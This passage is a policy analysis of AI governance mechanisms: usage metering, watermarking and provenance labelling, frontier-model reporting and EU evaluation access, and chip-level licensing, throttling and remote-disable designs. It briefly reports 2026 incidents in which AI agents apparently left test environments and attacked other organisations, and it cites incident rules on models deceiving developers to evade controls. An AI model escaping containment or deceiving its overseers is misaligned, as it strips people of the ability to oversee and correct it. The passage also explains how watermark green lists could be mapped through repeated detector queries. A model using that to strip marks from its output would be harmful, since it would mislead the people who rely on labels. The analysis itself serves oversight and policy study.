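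Aggregating usage figures can do a lot to protect a company's secrets. A quarterly figure for a whole company reveals little about any one experiment, whereas a daily figure would let rivals see when a big training run began. In Dean and Larsen's proposal, the public would see only percentages, but the underlying database would record each job's user, model and data. Somebody has to audit that database, because a company could otherwise label research as customer service. Aggregation therefore reduces the number of people who see the secrets, but auditors still have to see them. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

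Cryptography offers less than its supporters sometimes imply. A signature makes a reading hard to forge but no less revealing. Trusted execution environments could in principle release a single answer, such as "this run did not use the forbidden dataset", while hiding everything else. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that cloud companies could not yet check such details without seeing their customers' code or data. In 2026 Ansari found that the protected mode on existing AI chips still did not cover jobs spread across several chips, which include all large training runs. For now, metering can answer the trade-secret objection well for totals and fairly well for workload type, but methods for anything more detailed are mostly still at the research stage.

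### Duties on developers and cloud companies

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. The example run would exceed that threshold. The law relies on the developer's own figure, and Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures.

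The United States briefly had broader rules. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also called for cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for the identity checks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

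Two bills before Congress would affect cloud companies indirectly. If the Remote Access Security Act extended export controls to some remote use of chips, cloud companies could hardly comply without knowing who their customers were. The Chip Security Act would allow a register of chip users, which might draw on cloud companies' records. Neither bill requires companies to meter usage. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects power and temperature readings, which are among the inputs to Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. Nvidia may therefore be able to tell which overseas customers are training models, although no law requires it to.

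## Watermarks and provenance labels on AI output

A watermark is a hidden mark by which a detector can recognise AI-generated text, pictures, sound or video, and a provenance label is a record of where a file came from. The European Union, California and China now all require companies to mark or label AI output. Some watermarks depend on a secret key that a government might ask to hold, as in key escrow. Unlike an escrowed key that unlocks encrypted data, a watermark key only lets its holder check whether a text or picture they already have carries the watermark.

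### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more, and then picks one at random, with the highest-scoring tokens the most likely. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a pattern in these choices. In the version with a secret key, the software that runs the model does the following for each token:

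1. It combines the key with the token or tokens just before, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list. The same key and the same preceding tokens always produce the same split.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks a token as usual, and the process begins again with a new split.

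If "pleasant" and "nice" fit a sentence equally well but only "pleasant" is green, the model will probably write "pleasant". When only one word fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus for green words is usually too small to change the choice.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. A person writing without the key would also use some green tokens by chance, so the detector tests whether there are too many:

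z = (g − pT) / √(T p (1 − p))

where g is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens and p is the green share of the vocabulary. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 140 green tokens. An unmarked text would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. The z-score is 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7, and the odds of an unmarked text scoring that high are roughly one in 130 million.

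Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly used a threshold of z = 4, which a 200-token text reaches with 129 green tokens. At that threshold, about three in 100,000 unmarked texts would trigger a false alarm. In a test on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from a small language model, the marked passages averaged about 160 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. It mostly missed highly predictable passages, such as text the model had memorised, where the bonus could change few of the token choices.

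### Marks in images and signed labels

Image watermarks work differently because an image has no sequence of words to count. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's system, which uses an encoder to add an invisible mark to a finished picture and a decoder to detect it. The system works with any image model because the mark is added after the picture is made. The mark can also carry a payload, a small amount of data that the company can adapt to different models, users and purposes. The text watermark described above carries no data, so its detector only reports whether the mark is there.

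C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to a file. The software that makes a picture writes down what made it and when, adds a hash of the picture, and signs the record. Anyone can check the signature with a public key. If somebody has altered the picture or the record, the check fails. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, C2PA also has a "durable" form, in which a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture helps software find a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

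People can remove all of these marks, and metadata (the descriptive data stored with a file) is the easiest to remove. This limits the marks' value against people determined to deceive, but removing them doesn't give anyone access to anything.

### What the law requires in late 2026

| Law | Who has to act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of new generative AI systems | 2 August 2026 |
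| | Providers of systems already on the market by then | 2 December 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers | 2 August 2026, with revised duties since 30 September |
| | Large online platforms, and sites that offer models for download | 1 January 2027 |
| | Makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices | 1 January 2028 |
| China's labelling measures | AI providers and online platforms | 1 September 2025 |

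Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect, but it does not prescribe a technique. Article 50(4) separately requires visible labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 sets a later compliance date for older systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation's text.

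Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code asks signatories to give users a detection tool, normally free of charge. It restricts less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

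California's act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Legislators passed it in 2024 to take effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it to August 2026 and added the later duties for platforms and device makers. Eight weeks after the act took effect, another bill, SB 1000, rewrote much of it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the act had applied only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and that SB 1000 removed this threshold.

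The text of SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026) requires a "latent disclosure", one that people do not easily notice, wherever technically feasible. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider must also offer a free public tool that checks files for this disclosure. The tool may not reveal personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. Providers may limit access to the tool to prevent misuse, or send users to another company's tool.

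SB 1000 also deals with companies that license a model and then disable its marking. A provider that learns of this has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice, and a company that receives the notice has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop using the system. This is a legal power over someone else's system, but the act does not require a technical means of switching that system off or require the provider to monitor its licensees.

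China's measures are older and broader. *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Mok, 2025) reports that four government agencies, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, issued them in March 2025. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* describes one kind of label that users can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a serial number for the content. The measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, forge or conceal the labels, or to supply tools for doing so. Platforms that distribute content must verify the labels.

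### Who holds the key, and what it opens

Reading a C2PA label requires no secret. A provider that uses a secret-key text watermark must hold the key because it needs the key to write the mark. The provider can let others submit texts to a detector it runs, or it can share the key.

A government that obtained the key could test any text it already had for the watermark. It could not use the key to see the user's prompt, open the user's files, or run, alter or stop the model. For example, in the simplified scheme that *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes, the secret key is just the green list, a single list of words and word fragments used for the whole text.

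Anyone who receives a watermarked text can read it without a key, which distinguishes a watermark key from an escrowed one. People might confuse the two because a third party could hold either, and because a watermark travels with a text much as Clipper's access field travelled with a call. But the access field contained an encrypted copy of the key to the call, which a watermark does not.

A stolen watermark key resembles a stolen signing key. The thief could rewrite a genuine memo using mostly "green" words, the ones the watermark favors, so that the detector attributed it to a machine, or rework a model's output until it passed as human writing. Abelson and colleagues' 1997 objection to third parties holding signature keys therefore applies here too. A government that wants to check a text can use the provider's detector. Giving the government a copy of the key as well would mainly create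 another place to steal it from.

A public detector carries some risk because someone who submits enough texts can gradually work out which tokens are green. If each green list depends on one preceding token and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, mapping every list would take about 2.5 billion tokens (50,000²). Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider at least part of this mapping feasible. If each list depends on two preceding tokens, the figure rises to 125 trillion. The risk justifies watching for unusual numbers of queries, as California's act allows, but not closing the detector to the public.

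### Marks that identify the user

The analysis changes if the watermark identifies a person. A provider could do this by giving each customer a separate key and testing a text against every key to find out who generated it.

Testing more keys produces more false matches. With a million customers and a threshold of z = 4, a single text would match about 30 customers by chance. Raising the threshold to about z = 7, or 150 green tokens out of 200, would cut the risk of any false match to about one in a million. Marked passages in the 2023 experiment averaged about 160 green tokens, so one long paragraph could often identify a customer. An image watermark could identify the customer more directly by carrying an account number in its payload.

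Many colour laser printers set a precedent by adding a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the pattern from one Xerox model and found that it recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The dots can link an anonymous leaflet to a particular machine, and sales records may link the machine to a buyer, but the dots do not give anyone access to the printer or its owner's computer.

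Ordinary logs can identify a person without any mark. In 2017 readers noticed yellow dots on a leaked National Security Agency (NSA) report published by the news site The Intercept. But by the FBI's account, the NSA's own records showed that six people had printed the report, and only one of them, Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the site. AI companies often keep records of what their customers generate, so an identifying mark is most useful when a company has deleted its records or the government cannot compel it to hand them over.

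California's unique identifier and China's serial number don't have to name the user, but they can still identify the user if the provider's records link them to an account. An official who finds a picture could then read its number and order the provider to say who made it. This is like serving a search warrant on an email company, and it is exceptional access only if the official can search the provider's records directly.

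An identifying mark shares one of the worst features of key escrow. Published texts and pictures keep their marks, so someone who stole the customers' keys could also identify who wrote older texts. The provider could limit the damage by changing the keys regularly and destroying old ones, but then it could no longer trace old texts itself.

### A detector that only the state can use

The other feature to watch for is secret detection, in which only the government can test whether content came from a model. Officials could then dismiss a genuine photograph as a fake, and nobody outside the government could check. If a public tool wrongly labels a journalist's photograph as AI-generated, the journalist can run the test again, show it to others and dispute the result. Secret detection would give officials unchecked power over what counts as evidence, though not access to the model or the journalist's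 files.

The green-list method cannot easily restrict detection to the state, because the provider needs the key to write the mark. A government could get around this by making the provider encrypt each user's account number with the government's public key and put the result in the mark. Only officials could then decrypt the number, and they could find out who had made a picture without asking or alerting the provider.

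This would be the closest a watermark could come to exceptional access, because it would give the state a piece of customer information that it would otherwise have to request. It still would not give the state access to anything else. The EU code and California's act instead favour free public detection, and California restricts what the detection tool may reveal about people.

| Question | Anonymous mark | Serial number linked to the provider's records | Identity that only the state can read |
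|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the capability? | The provider, or anyone if detection is public | Others may read the number, but the provider holds the records | The state |
| Can they use it without an act by the operator? | Yes, if they have the key or the mark needs none | Not to identify the user | Yes |
| What does it do? | Reports that a model made the content | Reports the number, then the user's identity | Reports the user's identity |
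| Would it exist without the mandate? | Partly, since companies already used such marks | Partly | Almost certainly not |

### Checking private messages

A duty to look for marks may threaten privacy more than the marks themselves do. From January 2027, California will require large online platforms to detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute. These platforms include messaging services that have more than two million monthly users and let someone send content to more than 100 people at once.

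A public social network can already see the content its users post, but on a messaging service with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipients can see it. Assembly Bill No. 853 does not explain how such a service should comply. The service could have its app check each file on the user's phone and show the result only to that user, so the company would learn nothing. If the app instead sent the results to the company, it would begin to resemble Apple's abandoned photo scanner. If the service weakened its encryption so that its servers could look for labels, it would create a new way to read private messages, and the full case against exceptional access would apply.

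## Reporting, audit and inspection duties

A regulator can also learn about an AI system by requiring its developer to describe it or let someone examine it. These duties range from publishing a safety policy to giving officials the model's weights. California and New York impose duties near the mild end of that range, while the European Union's extend to handing over weights. Each step gives outsiders more access to the system, but the duties don't come close to exceptional access until officials receive their own credentials.

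### Published safety frameworks

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, signed into law in 2025, covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning. It places the most extensive duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk and what they do about it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover how the developer protects unreleased weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company.

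A large developer must follow its own framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Each violation of the framework can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law of this type.

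Publishing a framework does not give anyone access to any system. California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so the law mainly made an existing practice mandatory.

The threshold may be a bigger weakness than anything in the duties. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models are not frontier models under either state's law, going by Kaplan's disclosure about training computation. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. From 2027, a California department will recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

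### Incident reports

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of the following:

- access to a model's weights without permission, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

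The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on labelling AI output, sets the deadlines for these reports. CSET explains that regulators will assume that a company following the code is complying with the law. The table uses the code's text as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| | California | New York | EU code |
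|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
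| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| Stolen weights | Only if the theft leads to death or injury, or to catastrophic harm | The same | 5 days |

The row on stolen weights shows how narrow the American definition is. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft to either state until somebody was hurt. Unless a model had also deceived its developer, the 2026 incidents in which agents left their testing environments and attacked other organisations may not have been reportable either, since nobody appears to have been injured.

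A Californian report can be very short. It must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally. The European code requires much more. A company's final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must include an analysis of the causes that covers the model's outputs and "the inputs used". Some of those inputs could be a customer's words, so a report can pass content to a regulator, although the company writes the report and can leave out what other EU laws forbid it to share.

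Both states also require large developers to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries cover unreleased models, which the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day reports would not. In California the developer can set a different schedule by notifying the state, but in New York the office has to agree.

By the four questions, these reports are far from exceptional access. The developer holds the information and has to report it, and the regulator receives a description of the system. The same is true when an exporter reports a diverted chip. SB 53's whistleblower protection is a partial exception, because employees who manage safety risks may tell the attorney general about a serious danger without the company's permission. The state can then learn something the company would have preferred to hide, but it gets no connection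 to the company's systems.

One New York rule looks more like an operating licence. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement listing the developer's owners, addresses and contacts. The statement must be renewed at least every two years. A model would keep running if its developer failed to file the statement, unlike a chip that would stop working without a licence. The specific penalty is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so a full year's delay would cost less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered.

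### Documents on request

A power to request documents lets the regulator choose the subject, whereas the developer decides what to write in an incident report. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91* sets out the European Commission's power, in force since 2 August 2026, to request documentation and information from developers of general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the law's enforcement, and notes that the Commission can fine a company for not answering or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

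Companies that follow the European code must keep a detailed description of each model's architecture, safety tests and safeguards ready for the AI Office for at least ten years after release. Such a file would be very useful to a competitor. Much of the information would exist anyway, but the code requires companies to write these descriptions and keep them up to date. Only certain other records, such as the reasons for key safety decisions, can be left in separate places until the AI Office asks for them.

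New York's office can add reporting duties by regulation, such as requiring developers to submit their frameworks or to provide more information after an incident. The clause covers only reporting and publication, so it would not let the office demand a login.

As with the search warrant for a suspect's emails, the regulator may end up with secrets but depends on the company's cooperation each time.

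### Auditors and the federal plans

An auditor is supposed to notice what a company leaves out of its own reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but neither law requires an audit.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary action by companies. A June 2026 executive order covered voluntary vetting of AI models. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before the standards are set.

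The accord gives outsiders little power over a model. The company selects the auditor, pays for the work and decides what the auditor sees. This protects the company's systems but weakens the audit. An outside assessor may see much that it cannot publish, as in METR's heavily redacted review of Anthropic's research.

The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would also require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and continuing assessments, with requirements that depend on the developer's size. A company would find it harder to refuse an auditor with a legal mandate, but someone there would still have to grant the auditor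 access. If an audit firm instead received a permanent login to check whenever it liked, it would be an outsider with exceptional access, even though it is not a government.

The bill is also meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By its own terms, SB 53 gives way where federal law pre-empts it, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed such a law. In mid-September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) described dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, and in late October AEI still presented the state laws as the rules governing the most powerful models. The accord cannot override a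 state law, because it is voluntary.

The California and New York laws also let the state office accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, if the federal one is at least as strict. A developer could then meet California's requirement by reporting incidents only to the federal government, but New York would still require a copy.

### When officials test the model

The EU goes furthest. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company is complying with the law, if the documents it has obtained are not enough. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The request must state its legal basis,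 purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing.

"Access" could mean little more than an ordinary customer's account. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July, makes clear that it can mean much more. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission may ask for:

- access to the model through a programming interface, or the access that people inside the company have
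- the source code and the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it is interacting with someone
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees

The company may not impose technical limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

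Whether this is exceptional access depends on how the company provides it. If evaluators sit in the company's office while an engineer runs their tests, it is an inspection, because the engineer has to act and can watch. If they instead receive credentials that let them log in from Brussels at any time, without anyone at the company having to act, the Commission has exceptional access by the strict definition for as long as the credentials work. It may also be able to change the system's behaviour as well as read its contents.

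This access still differs greatly from Clipper. The company creates the credentials after it receives a reasoned decision about one model, so no official holds a key to every model in advance. The company can see when the evaluation has begun and, since it runs the system, can cancel the credentials, though doing so too early could bring a fine.

None of these laws requires a developer to give an agency permanent credentials or a copy of the weights to keep. But the EU's limits on duration could be more explicit. The regulation requires the Commission to set a deadline for the company to grant access, which is different from a date when access ends. The access has to be appropriate to the evaluation, and a separate rule requires the Commission to define the duration of any real-time sharing of information, so a company could reasonably argue that access must end with the evaluation. An expiry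 date in every decision would remove the doubt.

The rule on logging sensibly aims to prevent a company from seeing the Commission's test questions, because the company might train its model to answer them, and the results would then be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. But a company would also use logs to detect that someone had stolen an evaluator's password. A lack of such records helped the Greek wiretappers go unnoticed for ten months. The regulation leaves room for a compromise, since it allows the Commission to switch off logging only to the extent necessary. An independent party could keep encrypted logs that the developer could open only after a suspected break-in.

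Testing an isolated copy of the model would also reduce the danger, because a mistake in altering its state would spoil only the test and not affect customers of the live service. The regulation does not require an isolated copy, but it would presumably allow one that behaved like the original and ran fast enough. Weights are safest if evaluators examine them on the developer's machines, because nobody can revoke a copy once it has left those machines.

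The same regulation gives the Commission a quicker form of the order described earlier. In an urgent case with an apparent breach of the law, it may impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The provider would still have to carry out the order.

| Duty | Who holds the capability? | Can they use it without an act by the operator? | What does it do? | Would it exist without the mandate? |
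|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | The developer | No | Reports facts | Mostly |
| Incident report | The developer | No | Reports facts, occasionally with some content | Partly |
| Documents on request | The developer | No | Reports facts and may reveal trade secrets | Much of the information would |
| Audit | The auditor, once admitted | No, unless the auditor has its own login | Reads what the developer shows | Partly |
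| Official evaluation with credentials | The Commission or its experts | Yes, until the credentials expire | Reads content and may change behaviour | Rarely |

### Regulators' files as targets

The security objection to these duties is that a regulator collects sensitive material from many companies in one place and may protect it less well than the companies would. This has happened repeatedly in other industries.

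In 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission disclosed that hackers had broken into EDGAR, the system companies use to file financial reports, through a flaw in the part meant for test filings. The commission later charged traders with making at least $4.1 million from stolen, unpublished earnings announcements. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency announced that attackers had obtained documents from Pfizer and BioNTech's application for approval of their COVID-19 vaccine. Some appeared online the next month, and the agency said somebody had altered part of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

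In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, told Congress that intruders had read staff emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. A year earlier, hackers breached the online tool that CISA used to collect security filings from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything, but warned companies that the hackers might have seen plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. The AI Kill Switch Act would also operate through CISA.

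Defenders of reporting can reply that a leaked report exposes information about a system but does not give anyone control of it. The cases support this. The people who stole earnings announcements could trade on them but could not run the companies, and the bank regulator's emails did not let anyone move a bank's money.

The reply has a limit, because a list of a chemical plant's weaknesses does not give an attacker access but does help them choose where to try. An incident report that explains how someone got around a model's safeguards could be used the same way if the developer had not yet fixed the problem. If all the reports leaked at once, attackers could also see which companies had the same problem.

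Regulators can reduce this risk by collecting less. A thief would gain little from California's short statement but could gain considerably from a full European analysis of causes. California and New York both restrict who may see the internal-use summaries and exempt incident reports from public-records requests. New York's exemption for the summaries may contain a drafting mistake, because it refers to summaries filed under section 1421, while the duty to file them is in section 1422. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) still contains the discrepancy. The legislature clearly meant to protect the summaries, but a journalist or a competitor could try to use the discrepancy to obtain them.

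The reply does not work for test credentials. Someone who stole an evaluator's credentials could do whatever the evaluator could, including copying the weights if the credentials allowed it, and might go unnoticed if logging was turned off.

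## Updates and combinations that turn one mechanism into another

Whether a mechanism is exceptional access depends on who can change it later and what engineers combine it with. A company can cancel an evaluator's password, but an AI chip stays in service for years, and new firmware can change what it does in that time. A chip that only reports its location this year might shut down in a prohibited country next year, with no change to the hardware.

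### One chip in five steps

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys an AI chip and runs it in its own data centre, so that the owner is also the operator. The arrangement then changes in five steps:

1. The chip reports its location to its owner.
2. It also reports its location to its maker.
3. The maker becomes able to require a firmware update.
4. An update makes the chip slow down outside permitted countries.
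5. A government gains the power to order that update.

A company with chips in several countries would want to know where they are even if no law required it, and at first no outsider is involved. Once the location reports also go to the chips' maker, an outsider learns where each chip is without anyone at the data centre having to act each time. But the maker can't do anything to the chips, and the owner can remove the reporting software and keep using them.

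In practice, both reports may be sent together. According to TechSpot, Nvidia's monitoring software shows owners their chips' locations on a dashboard hosted on Nvidia's cloud. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator can disable or remove the software.

Exceptional access begins when the maker can require an update and the chip will stop without it. If only a contract required updates, an owner who refused might lose the warranty but would still have a working chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how to remove that choice. The chip needs a new licence from time to time, and each licence states the oldest firmware version it allows. If the chip runs version 5 and its next licence requires version 6, the chip stops until the owner's technician installs version 6. Licences and updates can travel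 by any channel, so the owner cannot avoid the update by keeping the chip off the internet.

The first compulsory update might only fix a bug, and the chip would go on calculating and reporting its location as before. But the maker could now write different firmware, and the owner would have to run it or lose the use of the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite a description of a small processor inside Nvidia's chips that has full access to the rest of the chip, including the memory controllers. Firmware running there could in principle read model weights or customers' prompts, though it would still need a way to send them out of the building.

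The update that slows the chip abroad is one use of this power. It would probably not be hard to write, since Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, note that slowing a chip's clock could resemble the frequency controls such chips normally have. (The Chip Security Act's clause on geofencing would not direct officials to require such an update, but would not forbid it either.)

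Whoever keeps the list of permitted countries and runs the landmark servers would then control the chip's speed, and might be able to use that control for more than enforcing location rules. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, warn that if each location check identifies the chip, the landmarks' operator could shut down a particular chip by not answering its checks. Anonymous checks would make this harder, unless the operator refused to answer any chip that did not identify itself.

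If the maker could enforce its updates only by contract, exceptional access would instead begin with this slowdown. The owner would have agreed to install the update, but from then on an outsider could slow the chip without asking the owner.

A government that may order the update still needs the chip maker's staff to carry it out, because it gains no key of its own. The Commerce Department similarly needed Anthropic's staff in June 2026. But Anthropic was running the models it switched off, whereas a chip maker doesn't run the data centre. The maker might resist an order for fear of losing customers. Apart from that, the need for its cooperation protects the chip's owner no better than the two escrow agents protected the owner of a Clipper telephone.

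| Step | Who holds the capability? | Can they use it without an act by the operator? | What does it do? | Would it exist without the mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the owner | The owner | No, because the owner is the operator | Reports a fact | Yes |
| Reports to the maker | The maker | Yes, until the owner removes the software | Reports a fact | Partly |
| Compulsory updates | The maker | Yes, because refusal stops the chip | Can change behaviour or stop the chip, and perhaps read content | The signing key would, but probably not the compulsion |
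| Slowdown outside permitted countries | Whoever controls the list and the landmarks | Yes | Slows the chip | Probably not |
| Government order | The maker, on the government's orders | Yes | Whatever the ordered firmware does | No |

### Joining a check to an expiring permission

A mechanism can also change class when engineers combine it with another one. *5G CATS*, by engineers at Texas A&M University, combines a location check with a licence. Each chip's package would contain a 5G radio, and each approved site would have a private 5G cell run by a licensed carrier. A verifier, either a regulator or its agent, sends the chip a challenge through the cell and times the reply. If the reply is correct and fast enough, the verifier returns a signed "lease" that lets the chip compute until a set time. If not, the chip halts when its current lease runs out and resumes after the next successful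 check. Cutting the radio link also halts the chip.

The leases replace a harsher design in which a failed check erased a secret key that the chip needed to start up again. Rajaraman and colleagues set their time limit so that about one honest reply in 1,000 arrives too late, so key erasure would eventually have disabled lawful chips permanently. With leases, a chip that replies late loses at most one lease period of use. The verifier flags a chip only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip averages one failure in that many checks and has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching nine. In simulations, the verifier rejected every reply sent through a 300-kilometre fibre relay, though real hardware might do worse.

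Lawful owners would be much better off with leases than with key erasure, but the verifier would still have power over them. A location check alone would tell the verifier roughly where a chip was, while a lease would also let it stop any chip by withholding renewal. It could do this because the chip had moved or because it disapproved of the owner, and the chip would stop either way.

A usage counter changes class in the same way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* divides a licensing system into a meter, a licence and a "throttling action", which slows or stops the chip once the meter reaches the licensed amount. A meter by itself only reports usage. If the owner sets the limit, the system caps usage at a level the owner chose. If only an outsider's signature can raise the limit, the counter becomes part of a remote off switch. The clock-cycle allowance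 in Petrie's firmware design is a metered licence of this kind.

The conversion might need little new hardware. Ansari cites a RAND proposal to add logic that compares the H100's existing counters with a maximum set by a licence. A cap on clock cycles would limit every use alike, whereas a cap on traffic between chips would mainly limit jobs that run on many chips at once, such as training a large model.

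Joining the two can also make the meter's reports a condition of keeping the chip running. An owner might hoard licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests that regulators could demand signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. Petrie and Aarne would go further and make the next licence depend on evidence that the chip's work had followed agreed rules. An owner who refuses to send an ordinary usage report may face a fine but can keep using the chip, whereas refusing to send a report that the next licence depends on stops the chip.

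### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal for hardware of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part report on it, which appeared in April 2025. The aim was to let rival states check each other's AI work without seeing its secrets. The design has three parts:

- a secure enclosure around the chip, which wipes its secret keys if anyone tampers with it and can also disable the chip permanently
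- a guarantee processor, a small separate processor inside the enclosure, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can see everything that goes in or out
- an optional set of rules in the guarantee processor's firmware, which authorised parties can update

The same hardware can verify compliance with a training limit or enforce it. To measure a training run, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed to a result and sends those counts with the data. Separate counts prevent double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 and passes it back, the true total is 3,000, but a single running sum could reach 5,000. The processor can then sign a certificate that the model took fewer than, say, 10²⁶ operations, and the owner can decide whether to show it to an inspector. With different firmware,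 the processor could use the same counts to block the operation that would cross the limit. Petrie and colleagues think a device could probably enforce any claim it can check by itself.

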